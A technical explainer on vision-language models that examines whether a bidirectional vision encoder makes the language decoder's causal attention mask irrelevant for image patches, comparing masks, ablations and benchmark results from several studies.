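# Whether bidirectional vision encoders make the language decoder's causal mask irrelevant for image patches

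## How image patches reach a language decoder, and what the causal mask blocks

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or a transcription of a street sign. Most of these models join two networks that were developed separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, one for each small square, or patch, of the picture. A language decoder, the kind of network behind chatbots, then processes those vectors in one sequence with the words of the prompt and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

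In the vision encoder, every patch can draw on every other, but the language decoder's causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The mask suits text, because a model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word. Image patches have no natural order, but the decoder lines them up row by row and applies the same mask. One view holds that this does no harm, since the encoder has already spread context from the whole image across the patches. The opposing view holds that the blocked links matter because the decoder continues to process the image. To weigh these views, it helps to know which links the mask blocks and how a blocked link could affect an answer.

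### From pixels to a sequence

LLaVA-1.5 is about the simplest case. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from CLIP, an encoder OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and Vicuna, a language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It is an old model, but researchers still use it as a test bed, for example in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

The input image is 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). CLIP maps each patch to a vector and passes all 576 vectors through its layers (24, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026)). At every layer, any patch can take in information from any other. The output is still 576 vectors, one per patch, but each may now carry information from distant parts of the image.

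Next comes the connector, a two-layer network that maps each encoder output into the decoder's input space. It works on one vector at a time and so mixes nothing between patches. From this point on, the vector that stands for a patch is an image token. Some models pool patches on the way: in InternVL3.5, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes it, each block of 2 by 2 becomes a single image token, and a grid of 32 by 32 shrinks to 256 tokens. (Other models split a large image and encode the pieces separately, or do without a pretrained encoder.)

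The decoder takes a sequence, so the grid of patches is flattened in raster order, left to right and then top to bottom. Image token 0 is the top left corner, token 23 the top right, token 24 the start of the second row, and token 575 the bottom right. Flattening distorts distance, because patches that are side by side end up one step apart in the sequence, while patches stacked vertically end up 24 steps apart. Tokens 23 and 24 are neighbours in the sequence even though they lie on opposite edges of the picture.

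The decoder's input usually starts with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), followed by the image tokens, the user's text, and then whatever the model has written so far (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025, *STAR*). In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, this sequence passes through 32 decoder layers.

### Attention and the three masks

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. From the vector of each token *i*, a layer computes a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The score of token *j* for token *i* is

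s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the query vector. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + M(i, j)) / Σₙ exp(s(i, n) + M(i, n))

It then takes the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j), applies another linear map, and adds the result to token *i*'s vector. A real layer runs many such "heads" in parallel, all under the same mask.

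The mask is the term M. Where M(i, j) is 0, the link from *j* to *i* is open. Where it is −∞, the exponential is zero and nothing flows from *j* to *i*. The encoder has no such term. For the decoder, let I be the set of image positions and P the set of all prompt positions (system prompt, image and question together). Three masks matter here:

Causal mask: M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise.

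Image-bidirectional mask: M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, or if i and j are both in I, and −∞ otherwise.

Prefix mask: M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, or if i and j are both in P, and −∞ otherwise.

LLaVA-1.5 uses the first mask, Google's Gemma 3 the second and Google's PaliGemma the third. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) described the second mask in this form in *From Drop-off to Recovery* and retrained LLaVA-type models with it to compare them with causal counterparts.

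The 576 image tokens form 576 × 576 = 331,776 ordered pairs (*i*, *j*). The causal mask blocks the 576 × 575 / 2 = 165,600 pairs in which *j* comes after *i*. The other 166,176 stay open, including the 576 pairs of a token with itself. For N image tokens, the blocked share is (N − 1)/(2N), so it stays just under half at any resolution.

The causal mask blocks much more attention for patches near the top of the image than for those near the bottom. Image token 0 attends to no other image token, while token 575 attends to all 575 others. A token near the centre, in the thirteenth row and thirteenth column, attends to 300 others, made up of the twelve full rows above it and the twelve patches to its left. No image token attends to the patch immediately below it or the one immediately to its right. The image-bidirectional and prefix masks allow all 331,776 pairs of image tokens.

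### How a blocked link can reach the answer

*Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models* (Kuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the decoder's attention into three blocks: image tokens attending to image tokens, text attending to image tokens, and text attending to text. When the question follows the image, j ≤ i holds for every image token *j* and every question or answer token *i*, so the causal mask leaves the whole text-to-image block open. The other two masks only add links. Under all three masks, the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its answer, attends to all 576 image tokens at every layer.

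For a decoder with fixed weights, switching from the causal mask to the image-bidirectional mask changes only the image-to-image block, so any change in the answer must come through patch-to-patch attention. The prefix mask opens the same patch-to-patch links, but it also lets image tokens attend to the question, system-prompt tokens attend to everything after them, and early words of the question attend to later ones. A gain from the prefix mask could come from any of these changes.

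The number of layers also matters. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the first layer, attention works only on the tokens' input embeddings. In the second, it works on vectors that the first layer has already altered, which makes it possible to compose one attention head with another. They describe this as the key difference between one-layer and two-layer models.

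For images, this means that in a decoder with a single layer, the text tokens would attend to the 576 connector outputs unchanged. The mask would still change the layer's outputs at the image positions, but no later layer would use them, so the answer would be identical under all three masks. Training would also be the same, provided the loss covers only the answer. The mask starts to matter at the second layer, where text tokens attend to image tokens that the first layer has updated under a particular mask. For the same reason, patch-to-patch attention in the last layer never affects the answer, so in a 32-layer decoder the mask on image tokens can influence the answer through 31 layers.

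A toy example shows how much the causal mask can favour early image tokens. Suppose there are three image tokens, A, B and C, in that order, and every token spreads its attention equally over the tokens it can attend to. After one layer under the causal mask, the first position still holds only A, the second holds half A and half B, and the third holds a third of each. A text token that averages these three positions in the second layer gets 11/18 of A, 5/18 of B and 2/18 of C. Under the image-bidirectional mask, it gets a third of each. The example has no position signal, so the tilt towards A comes from the mask alone. A real decoder adds the attention output to the token's old vector, so each position keeps more of its own content, and learned attention is far from uniform. The tilt could be much weaker in practice, or a trained model could have learned to offset it.

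*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves what happens to this tilt as the number of layers grows without limit. The paper treats a mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from *j* to *i* wherever *i* may attend to *j*, and adds up the influence along all paths, one step per layer. Under the causal mask, the first token's share in the context of every other token tends to one, whatever the content. Under a prefix mask, the influence concentrates on the prefix tokens as a group, and each of them keeps a share that does not vanish. The theorem covers a simplified, attention-only network that does not add each layer's output to its input, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in 32 layers. In LLaVA, the first token belongs to the system prompt, so the image-bidirectional mask evens out the influence of the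 image tokens relative to each other but leaves the first token's advantage in place.

### Later patches and the later question

The causal mask prevents an image token from attending to the patches after it in raster order and to the question that follows the image. These two restrictions have very different implications for the claim that the encoder makes the mask irrelevant.

The encoder's output for the top left corner of an image may already carry information about later patches, such as those at the bottom right, because 24 layers of unmasked attention connected them. How much it carries has to be measured. The user's question, however, never enters CLIP, so no amount of mixing between patches inside the encoder can add information about it. The 576 vectors are the same whether the user asks about the colour of the car or the number of windows.

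When the image comes first, image tokens in a causal decoder cannot draw on the question at any layer. They can attend to earlier image tokens and earlier text, but gain nothing from cues later in the instruction, as *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) explains. An image-bidirectional mask does not change this. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that image tokens in Gemma 3 attend to each other freely but still cannot attend to a question that follows. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) chose the prefix mask so that image tokens could "lookahead" at the task and update their vectors accordingly. Putting the question before the image achieves something similar under a plain causal mask, as does a connector that takes the instruction as an input, such as the one in InstructBLIP.

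*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines three masks that relax the causal mask for image tokens. The first, the image-bidirectional mask, lets image tokens attend to later image tokens. The second lets them attend to later text tokens, and the third allows both. Text tokens stay causal in all three, which is how the third mask differs from the prefix mask.

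| Mask | Image tokens attend to later patches | Image tokens attend to a later question | Question words attend to later question words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | no | no | no |
| Image-bidirectional | yes | no | no |
| Later text opened to image tokens | no | yes | no |
| Later image and text opened to image tokens | yes | yes | no |
| Prefix | yes | yes | yes |

The two views disagree only about the first column of answers. If a model improves when its image tokens gain access to the question, the improvement comes from that access, which is consistent with the view that the encoder has already done all the necessary mixing between patches.

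### The mask and the position encoding

If shuffling the image tokens changes the answer, the cause could be the causal mask, because a new order changes which tokens come before each one. It could also be the position encoding, which explicitly marks each token's place for the decoder.

Without a causal mask or position encoding, reordering the inputs to attention reorders its outputs in the same way, a property that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls permutation equivariance. Most current decoders break it with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score s(i, j) through the distance i − j. For an image in raster order, this is distance along the sequence, so in a grid 24 patches wide, the patch directly below another is 24 steps away.

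Position encodings can bias text-to-image attention even though all three masks leave it fully open. Kuo and colleagues point out that RoPE tends to lower the weight a text token gives to distant tokens. A question placed after the image is closer to the bottom right patches than to the top left ones, so it tends to give the top left less weight. This bias would also be present in a one-layer decoder. To remove it, they drop RoPE from the text-to-image block and give the image tokens learned position vectors instead, without changing the mask.

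The causal mask produces a position signal even without a position encoding. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove this for a simplified decoder with no position encoding, learned weights or feed-forward network. The inputs are unit vectors, and any two of them have the same expected inner product α, so nothing in the input distinguishes one position from another. In the first layer, counting positions from one, token *i* gives itself the weight e / (e + (i − 1)e^α) and each earlier token the weight e^α / (e + (i − 1)e^α). Its output is a weighted average of *i* vectors, and the norm of that average depends on *i*. After normalisation, the second-layer score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* is g(i) / (h(i)h(j)), where h(j), the norm of token *j*'s average, shrinks as *j* grows. Later keys therefore score higher, so each token favours the nearest earlier tokens.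 As before, the effect appears at the second layer because a layer has to take a masked layer's output as its input. Kim and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, all of which use RoPE, the causal mask makes RoPE's purely relative pattern depend on absolute position too.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces part of that dependence to the denominator of the attention weights. Under the causal mask, this denominator sums few terms for an early token and many for a late one, so the weights vary with position even where the scores depend only on distance. The researchers removed the mask from three text-only models without retraining them and measured how much of the absolute-position signal disappeared. For the first five positions, where the signal is by far the strongest, the mask accounted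 for 80% of it in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in a Llama 3.2 model and 49% in Mistral-7B. Past the first 25 tokens there was little signal. LLaVA's image tokens come after a system prompt, which takes up the earliest positions, so this mechanism probably matters less for them than those percentages suggest.

A shuffling test alone therefore can't show that the mask is responsible. A cleaner test changes the mask while keeping every token in its position. Pei and colleagues did this on a model trained with the causal mask, which shows how that model behaves when given attention links it never had in training. Wu, Kim and Akata instead trained separate models with different masks from the adapter stage onward, which shows how much the causal mask reduces performance once the weights have had a chance to adapt.

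### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

The claim that the encoder makes the mask irrelevant can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

Calling the mask irrelevant can mean that no information is lost. This is trivially true for the model as a whole, since the text tokens attend to all 576 connector outputs under any of the masks. The more interesting question is whether the vector at image token 0, halfway up the decoder, holds what it would have held if that token could attend to the later patches. Researchers test this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's frozen internal vectors.

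"Irrelevant" can also mean that the mask does not change the model's answers, which benchmark scores can test for the tasks they cover. Wu, Kim and Akata show that the mask can be irrelevant in this sense but not in the first. With the image-bidirectional mask, their probes identified the contents of the earliest patches more accurately, so the causal mask had deprived those positions of some information. Yet question-answering scores mostly held steady for the models with CLIP and with SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. The lost information was either not needed for those questions or available from other image tokens.

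The third meaning is that explanations do not change: a method that assigns shares of the answer to image tokens would give the same shares under either mask. Unchanged answers do not guarantee this. If the encoder mixes A, B and C so thoroughly that all three carry the same vector for any given image, the text token computes the same output under both masks, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector. But a method that follows the attention paths assigns A 11/18 of the result under the causal mask and 6/18 under the image-bidirectional one. The two explanations agree if the credit is traced back through the encoder to the pixels, since all three tokens depend on the pixels in the same way.

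## The case that the encoder has already done the mixing

A word enters the decoder as a fixed vector from a lookup table, the same in every sentence, so the decoder has to use attention to determine whether "bank" belongs with "river" or "loan". But an image token comes from a network that has already applied many layers of attention to the whole picture. Kuo and colleagues at ByteDance argue that if each image token already carries context from the others, it is redundant for the decoder to learn those relationships again.

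The argument has three steps:

1. Every encoder output depends on the whole image.
2. The text tokens can attend to every encoder output, so the causal mask puts nothing about the image out of reach.
3. Further exchange between image tokens in the decoder repeats work that the encoder has finished.

The first two steps follow from the architecture, although the first doesn't establish how much of the whole image each output carries. The third step is only partly certain. The decoder cannot add facts about the pixels that are missing from the encoder's outputs, but exchanging information between image tokens in the decoder could still make the facts already in those outputs easier to use. Whether it does is an empirical question.

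Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made the same argument earlier in *EE-MLLM*. They added that any mixing the encoder left undone can happen indirectly through the text, because text tokens gather information from many image tokens. If the question is whether the left cup is taller than the right one, a token in the question can collect information about both cups in one layer and compare them in a later one, without either cup's image tokens attending to the other's.

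The question remains open for recent models. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL as having a bidirectional encoder and a causal decoder, and treats the causal attention between patches as a bottleneck. On Kuo and colleagues' view, it is at most a minor bottleneck, because the text tokens can attend to all the patches.

### Replacing patch-to-patch attention with an identity matrix

Kuo and colleagues tested their argument by building a model without patch-to-patch attention, which they call D-Attn, short for Decomposed Attention. Let x(i) be the vector of image token *i* at the start of a decoder layer, and let W_v and W_o be the layer's value and output maps. Leaving aside normalisation and any text before the image, ordinary attention computes the update

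u(i) = W_o Σⱼ a(i, j) W_v x(j)

where the sum runs over the image tokens that *i* may attend to. D-Attn replaces the matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, so a(i, i) = 1 and every other weight is 0. Only one term of the sum survives:

u(i) = W_o W_v x(i)

A mask that lets each image token attend only to itself gives the same result. The numerator and denominator of the token's attention weight are then both exp(s(i, i)), so the weight is 1 whatever the score. The layer therefore needs no queries for image tokens, but it still needs their keys and values because text tokens attend to them.

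As before, the layer then adds the update to the old vector, giving h(i) = x(i) + W_o W_v x(i), and applies the feed-forward network, giving h(i) + FFN(h(i)). Ma, Zhou and colleagues use the same update in EE-MLLM and describe it as a decoder block without attention.

In such a model, the vector at an image position depends only on that position's encoder output, at every layer. The decoder can combine information from two patches only in the text tokens. Choosing a causal or an image-bidirectional mask makes no difference, because there is no attention between image tokens for either mask to allow or block.

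Text tokens keep their full attention to the image. Kuo and colleagues compute a text token's attention over the image and its attention over the text separately, then combine the two results with weights α and 1 − α. If S_V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its scores for image tokens, and S_T the same for text tokens, then

α = 1 / (1 + exp(S_T − S_V))

This is the ordinary softmax written in two parts, so it leaves the text token's output unchanged. The identity matrix can therefore be tested without any other change to the attention.

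The number of image-to-image scores grows linearly with the number of image tokens rather than quadratically. For 2,880 tokens, which some models use for a high-resolution image, the causal mask leaves about 4.1 million scores to compute, while the identity matrix has 2,880 diagonal entries that don't need to be computed. In Kuo and colleagues' training setup, the maximum number of image tokens that fit in memory rose from about 9,000 to 74,000, and a training step at equal length took 2.24 seconds instead of 11.25.

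Total arithmetic falls by less, because the feed-forward networks still process every image token. In *Streamline Without Sacrifice*, Wu, Lu and Liu (2025) skipped the image tokens' attention in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic for processing the prompt fell by only 18%, though the time fell by 60%.

### The ablation on Mistral 7B

Kuo and colleagues trained three models with a SigLIP encoder and the Mistral 7B decoder, using the same data and training recipe. The first had ordinary causal attention, the second had the identity matrix, and the third had the identity matrix and the changed position encodings (no RoPE between text and image, and learned position vectors on the image tokens).

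| Benchmark | Causal attention | Identity matrix | Identity matrix and changed position encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 62.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| MME (yes/no questions) | 1533.1 | 1507.6 | 1598.6 |
| MMBench (multiple choice, many skills) | 70.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| SEED (multiple choice, images only) | 70.5 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
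| LLaVA-W (open-ended questions) | 70.7 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| MMStar (questions that require the image) | 36.8 | 32.6 | 38.3 |

The first two columns of scores are the relevant comparison for the redundancy argument. Four scores rose and three fell. Kuo and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for most of the table but generous for MMStar. MMStar questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, and the fall from 36.8 to 32.6 removes more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. The table doesn't show how scores vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of any single change is noise.

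D-Attn's headline gains are much larger, but most appear only with the changed position encodings. The identity matrix accounts for 1.2 of the 6.1 points gained on TextVQA and 0.5 of the 9.1 on LLaVA-W. It lowered the scores on MME, MMBench and MMStar, but the new position encodings more than made up for the loss.

The same caution applies to the detailed results, because they come from the model with both changes. D-Attn improved most on spatial relations and on reading text, which might suggest that patches don't need to attend to each other even for tasks about layout. But Kuo and colleagues did not report a model with ordinary patch-to-patch attention and the changed position encodings, so readers can't tell from their table whether keeping that attention would have raised the scores further.

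### Other models trained without the links

In *SAISA*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image tokens get no attention update and change only through the feed-forward networks. It matched or beat the ordinary model on all six benchmarks tested, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on two of them to 2.6 on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. None of the six is mainly a test of reading text or charts.

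Ma, Zhou and colleagues got a slightly worse result. At the standard resolution, their model scored below LLaVA-1.5 on all eight benchmarks, averaging 47.1 against 48.1. At double the resolution, with a different encoder for both models, it scored lower on seven of the eight, averaging 53.1 against 54.4. At the standard resolution, both teams used the same encoder, decoder and training data as LLaVA-1.5, so gaps of about a point may be close to normal variation between training runs. Still, a lower score on all eight benchmarks looks more like a small real effect than chance.

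Cross-attention models offer another comparison because their image tokens never enter the decoder's sequence. Text tokens attend to the image through separate layers instead. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model with cross-attention and with image tokens in the sequence. The cross-attention version was 1.5 percent worse on average, but the gap was larger on ChartQA, where it scored 75.9 against 80.0, and on a test with infographics, where it scored 51.8 against 55.3. It did slightly better on GQA and on questions about science diagrams.

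The cross-attention version also lacks the feed-forward updates to image tokens. When Böhle and colleagues added these updates back in a smaller experiment, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.0, so some of the gap probably comes from missing per-token processing rather than missing exchange between patches.

These results support the claim that a model trained without patch-to-patch attention in the decoder can answer ordinary questions about photographs about as well as one trained with it. The evidence is weaker for charts, infographics and dense text.

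### From "removable" to "the mask is irrelevant"

The causal mask removes just under half of the possible links between image tokens. If the redundancy argument is correct, a model can do without all of these links, so removing some of them cannot matter.

This needs more premises than it might seem to.

First, removal must not lower performance on the tasks in question. Results on MMStar and ChartQA give reason to doubt this, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a loss on the few that depend on fine detail.

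The argument also assumes that the links the mask blocks are no more useful than the links it leaves open. Kuo and colleagues compared causal attention with no patch-to-patch attention, so they tested only the links from earlier patches. The links from later patches, which are the ones at issue, were missing from both models. The two sets of links are plausibly about equally useful, since mirroring and flipping an image would swap many of them. But two-way exchange might do something that one-way exchange can't. Causal patch-to-patch attention could also help and harm the model in equal measure, for example by adding useful context but also a bias towards early patches. Removing it would then leave the scores unchanged, while opening the links in both directions could raise them.

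A further premise concerns retraining. A model retrained without a link shows that the link is *dispensable*. It doesn't show that a model which has the link leaves it *unused*. During training, the feed-forward networks and the text tokens can take over work that image tokens would otherwise have done by attending to each other. In D-Attn the encoder could take over some of it as well, because Kuo and colleagues went on training the encoder at a tenth of the decoder's learning rate. (Yuan and colleagues and Ma, Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, so this can't explain their results.)

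LLaVA-1.5 uses patch-to-patch attention when trained normally, even though Yuan and colleagues could train it without that attention and lose no performance. In *Look Less, Reason More*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) bypassed the image tokens' attention in the normally trained model, without retraining it. They ranked the layers by how much each bypass changed the model's predictions on 20 examples from a benchmark, then bypassed the least important layers first. With 19 of the 32 layers bypassed, the average score over nine benchmarks was 100.3% of the original. With all 32 bypassed, it fell to 91.1%, with GQA dropping from 61.9 to 54.5 and a text-reading benchmark from 31.3 to 22.1.

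The bypass had its largest effects in the early and middle layers. It also drops the per-token update W_o W_v x(i), so the lost exchange between patches may not explain the whole decline. Even so, the trained model clearly relied on something that a retrained model does not need.

Wu, Lu and Liu made both comparisons in one study, using a LLaVA-NeXT-type model with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna decoder. They used five tests that require reading text in images, including documents and charts. The percentages below are relative to the unmodified model.

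| Where the removal starts | Links masked in the trained model | Model finetuned with the attention skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Layer 12 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Layer 16 | 100.2% | 99.9% |

When the removal covered every layer, finetuning recovered about two thirds of the loss. The remaining gap of nearly 13% counts against the strong form of the redundancy argument, although models of this type encode an image in separate pieces, so their encoder has not mixed the whole picture. When the removal covered only layer 16 onwards, it caused essentially no loss, even without finetuning. For decoders like this one, the evidence that patches have finished exchanging useful information is therefore much stronger for the second half of the network than for the first. Other decoders reach that point later. Qwen2-7B, for example, kept its full score only when Wu, Lu and Liu masked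 just the last quarter of the layers.

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports that replacing the attention scores in selected decoder layers of trained models with preset patterns, or even random noise, did not lower performance. The causal mask stayed in place and noisy weights still move information between patches, so the result suggests only that the exact weights matter little in those layers. It does not test whether letting patches attend to later patches would help.

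Finally, the inference applies only to the model's answers, not to explanations of how it reaches them. If LLaVA-1.5 routes information through patch-to-patch attention in its early layers, the mask affects those routes, and an explanation has to include them even if another model could have reached the same answer without them.

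## The case that the decoder goes on processing the image

In the redundancy argument, the encoder interprets the image and the decoder uses the result. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) reject this division in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*. They treat the decoder as a further stage of the vision encoder, one that continues to interpret the image by updating its tokens from layer to layer.

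On this view the causal mask is a design fault, because it lets late patches draw on much more of the image than early ones, even though image patches have no natural order. Kim and colleagues call this a severe imbalance. Their model, LLaViT (short for Large Language Models as extended Vision Transformers), changes LLaVA in three ways. Image tokens get their own query, key and value maps, the decoder uses the image-bidirectional mask, and the connector receives features from three depths of CLIP instead of one.

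### Matching image tokens to words

To find out what image tokens look like to the decoder, Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA-type model on the Qwen2.5-3B decoder and compared each image token v with the input vector w of every word in the vocabulary. Their measure was cosine similarity,

Ω(w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. At the decoder's input, the nearest words had nothing to do with the patch. Many were fragments of code such as "_status", and the best similarities were only about 0.1.

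A decoder scores every possible next word at every position, including the image positions, where the scores are normally ignored. At the output, by contrast, the top words at those positions often fitted the patch, such as "tail" and "belly" on a cat, or "helmets" and "guitar" in another picture. The model was never trained to name patches, because the loss covers only text. Kim and colleagues conclude that the decoder gradually translates image tokens into something close to language because this translation is necessary.

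These examples don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose which tokens to display and hand-picked two of the top three words for each. In the unedited version, the ordinary model often predicts a line break at image positions, because a line break always follows the last image token in the training data.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, used the same similarity measure and came to the opposite conclusion about the decoder's input. In LLaVA-1.5, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL models, they often found the correct object label among the five words nearest to an image token in the shallow and middle layers. This test is lenient because a match for any token counts, so an image with 576 tokens has 2,880 chances of a match. But they also built images with an object or a piece of text fitted into a single patch, and found that one token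 could carry the object's identity, colour and shape before any processing by the decoder.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of decoder, and part from the choice of words to compare the image tokens with. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) combined three decoders with three encoders and trained only the connector. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the patch. With fixed word vectors, as in Kim and colleagues' test, 34 to 62% of image tokens were readable from the input layer onward in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in models built on Qwen2. Qwen2.5 is closely related to Qwen2.

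Krojer and colleagues then compared image tokens instead with the vectors that words have in context. To get these vectors, they ran about three million captions through each decoder and stored the results at several layers. With this comparison, most image tokens were readable in every model at every layer, including the input. The input tokens were closest to text vectors from the middle of the decoder, roughly layers 8 to 16. So image tokens seem to enter the decoder already resembling words it has processed in context, a similarity that a comparison with fixed word vectors would miss.

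This undercuts the claim that image tokens arrive badly aligned with language, but it doesn't show that the decoder leaves them unchanged. Even if the decoder does translate them into language, the causal mask may not matter. A feed-forward network works on one token at a time and could turn a vector that means "cat's tail" into one that scores highly for the word "tail" without using any other patch. The mask matters only if the translation uses information from other image tokens, and word matching can't show whether it does.

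### Training without attention updates to image tokens

A more direct test is to remove the attention and see what breaks. Kim and colleagues trained models in which a decoder layer's attention does nothing to image tokens:

x′(i) = x(i) if *i* is an image token, and x(i) + Attn(i) otherwise

Here Attn(i) is the ordinary causal attention output for token *i*. Text tokens still attend to the image, and the feed-forward networks still update every image token. The encoder was a frozen CLIP model, as in LLaVA-1.5. Training used 622,000 captioned images and then the 665,000 instruction examples from LLaVA-1.5.

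The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks in four groups.

| Benchmarks | 3B, ordinary | 3B, no update | Change | 7B, ordinary | 7B, no update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-centric | 39.3 | 24.9 | −14.4 | 45.0 | 40.8 | −4.2 |
| Text reading (OCR) and charts | 27.4 | 10.7 | −16.7 | 31.8 | 27.6 | −4.2 |
| Knowledge | 67.5 | 64.6 | −2.9 | 71.7 | 69.8 | −1.9 |
| General | 65.9 | 50.2 | −15.7 | 68.5 | 67.0 | −1.5 |

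In the smaller model, performance fell most on charts and text and least on knowledge questions, which a language model can often answer without much detail from the image. One would expect this pattern if the decoder goes on processing the image.

The 3B model's scores, though, fell so far that it looks as if the model never properly learned to use the image, rather than just losing some context between patches. They dropped from 32.3 to 3.7 on OCRBench, a test of reading text, from 42.4 to 11.6 on TextVQA, and from 71.0 to 46.0 on MMBench. Kim and colleagues give one score per model, so a bad training run is hard to rule out. The 7B result is probably the better guide to what the attention contributes.

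The removal also takes away each image token's attention to itself and to the system prompt, as Ma, Qiu and colleagues' bypass does. The ordinary model is causal, as in Kuo and colleagues' ablation, so the links from later patches remain untested.

### Adding the links that the mask blocks

Kim and colleagues compared a model that used the causal mask with one that used the image-bidirectional mask. Both had separate query, key and value maps for image tokens.

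| Benchmarks | 3B, causal | 3B, image-bidirectional | 7B, causal | 7B, image-bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-centric | 44.7 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Text reading (OCR) and charts | 30.4 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| Knowledge | 68.2 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| General | 66.4 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 |

The average scores all rose, but only slightly. The most convincing gains are in text reading and charts, where all five benchmarks improved at both model sizes. In other categories, some individual scores fell. In the 3B model, for example, the score on RealWorldQA, one of only two vision-centric tests, fell from 55.3 to 54.1. The new mask adds only about 1.4% to the arithmetic in the 3B decoder.

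Separate maps helped more than the mask in most benchmark groups. On their own, they raised the 3B model's vision-centric average from 39.3 to 44.7 and its text and chart average from 27.4 to 30.4. They also add parameters, which begin training on the captions while the rest of the decoder is frozen. Kim and colleagues did not test the new mask on the plain model, so their results don't show its effect with the usual shared maps.

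Their ablations include a second comparison of the two masks, in models whose connector also receives features from three depths of CLIP. At 3B, switching to two-way attention raised the average on text and charts by only 0.4 points and moved the other three averages by 0.2 or less. At 7B, it raised text and charts by only 1.0 point, vision-centric tests by 1.9 and general tests by 1.2, but lowered knowledge by 1.1. The smaller gain on text could mean that some of what two-way attention supplies was already available inside the encoder but didn't reach the decoder without the extra features. With differences this small, it could also be noise.

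Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the opposite in *CogVLM*. They also gave image tokens their own weights inside the decoder, but opening the mask in both directions made all five of their scores slightly worse. Captioning on COCO fell from 142.8 to 141.0, OK-VQA from 59.3 to 57.4, and TextVQA from 45.3 to 45.1. They call the result slightly counterintuitive and suggest that the causal mask may suit the structure of a decoder trained on text, but they did not test that explanation.

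CogVLM's encoder, EVA2-E, has 4.4 billion parameters and is far larger than LLaViT's, so the decoder may have had less to add. The CogVLM ablation also did not include charts and documents, where LLaViT's gains were clearest. Either way, separate image weights do not guarantee a gain from two-way attention.

The removal test and the mask test together suggest that the attention links the causal mask allows matter more than the ones it blocks. In the 7B model, removing all attention updates lowered the score on text and charts by 4.2 points, while adding the links from later patches raised it by 1.4. The two figures start from different models, so the ratio is rough. Diminishing returns would make sense, because once the lower half of the image can draw on the upper half, some positions already hold a comparison between the two, and the text tokens can collect it from there. The early positions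 still lack information from later patches, which is what Wu, Kim and Akata's probes measure, but the answer may not depend on those positions.

### Why one model needs the attention and another does not

Kuo and colleagues also removed exchange between patches, and their D-Attn model scored about as well as before on most tests. Unlike the model in LLaViT's removal test, D-Attn keeps the value and output maps, trains its encoder and uses SigLIP instead of CLIP. It was also trained on 2.5 million examples, about twice as many as Kim and colleagues used.

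Any of these four advantages might have protected D-Attn, but the model that Yuan and colleagues trained had none of them and still lost no performance. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also deleted the whole attention update from LLaVA-1.5, and the model kept 100.2% of its original performance on average over nine benchmarks.

| Decoder | Encoder | Attention update to image tokens | Result after training |
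|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (D-Attn) | SigLIP, trained | value and output maps kept | four scores up, three down |
| Vicuna 7B, six benchmarks | CLIP, frozen | deleted | no losses |
| Vicuna 7B, nine benchmarks | CLIP, frozen | deleted | 100.2% of original |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CLIP, frozen | deleted | down 1.5 to 4.2 points |
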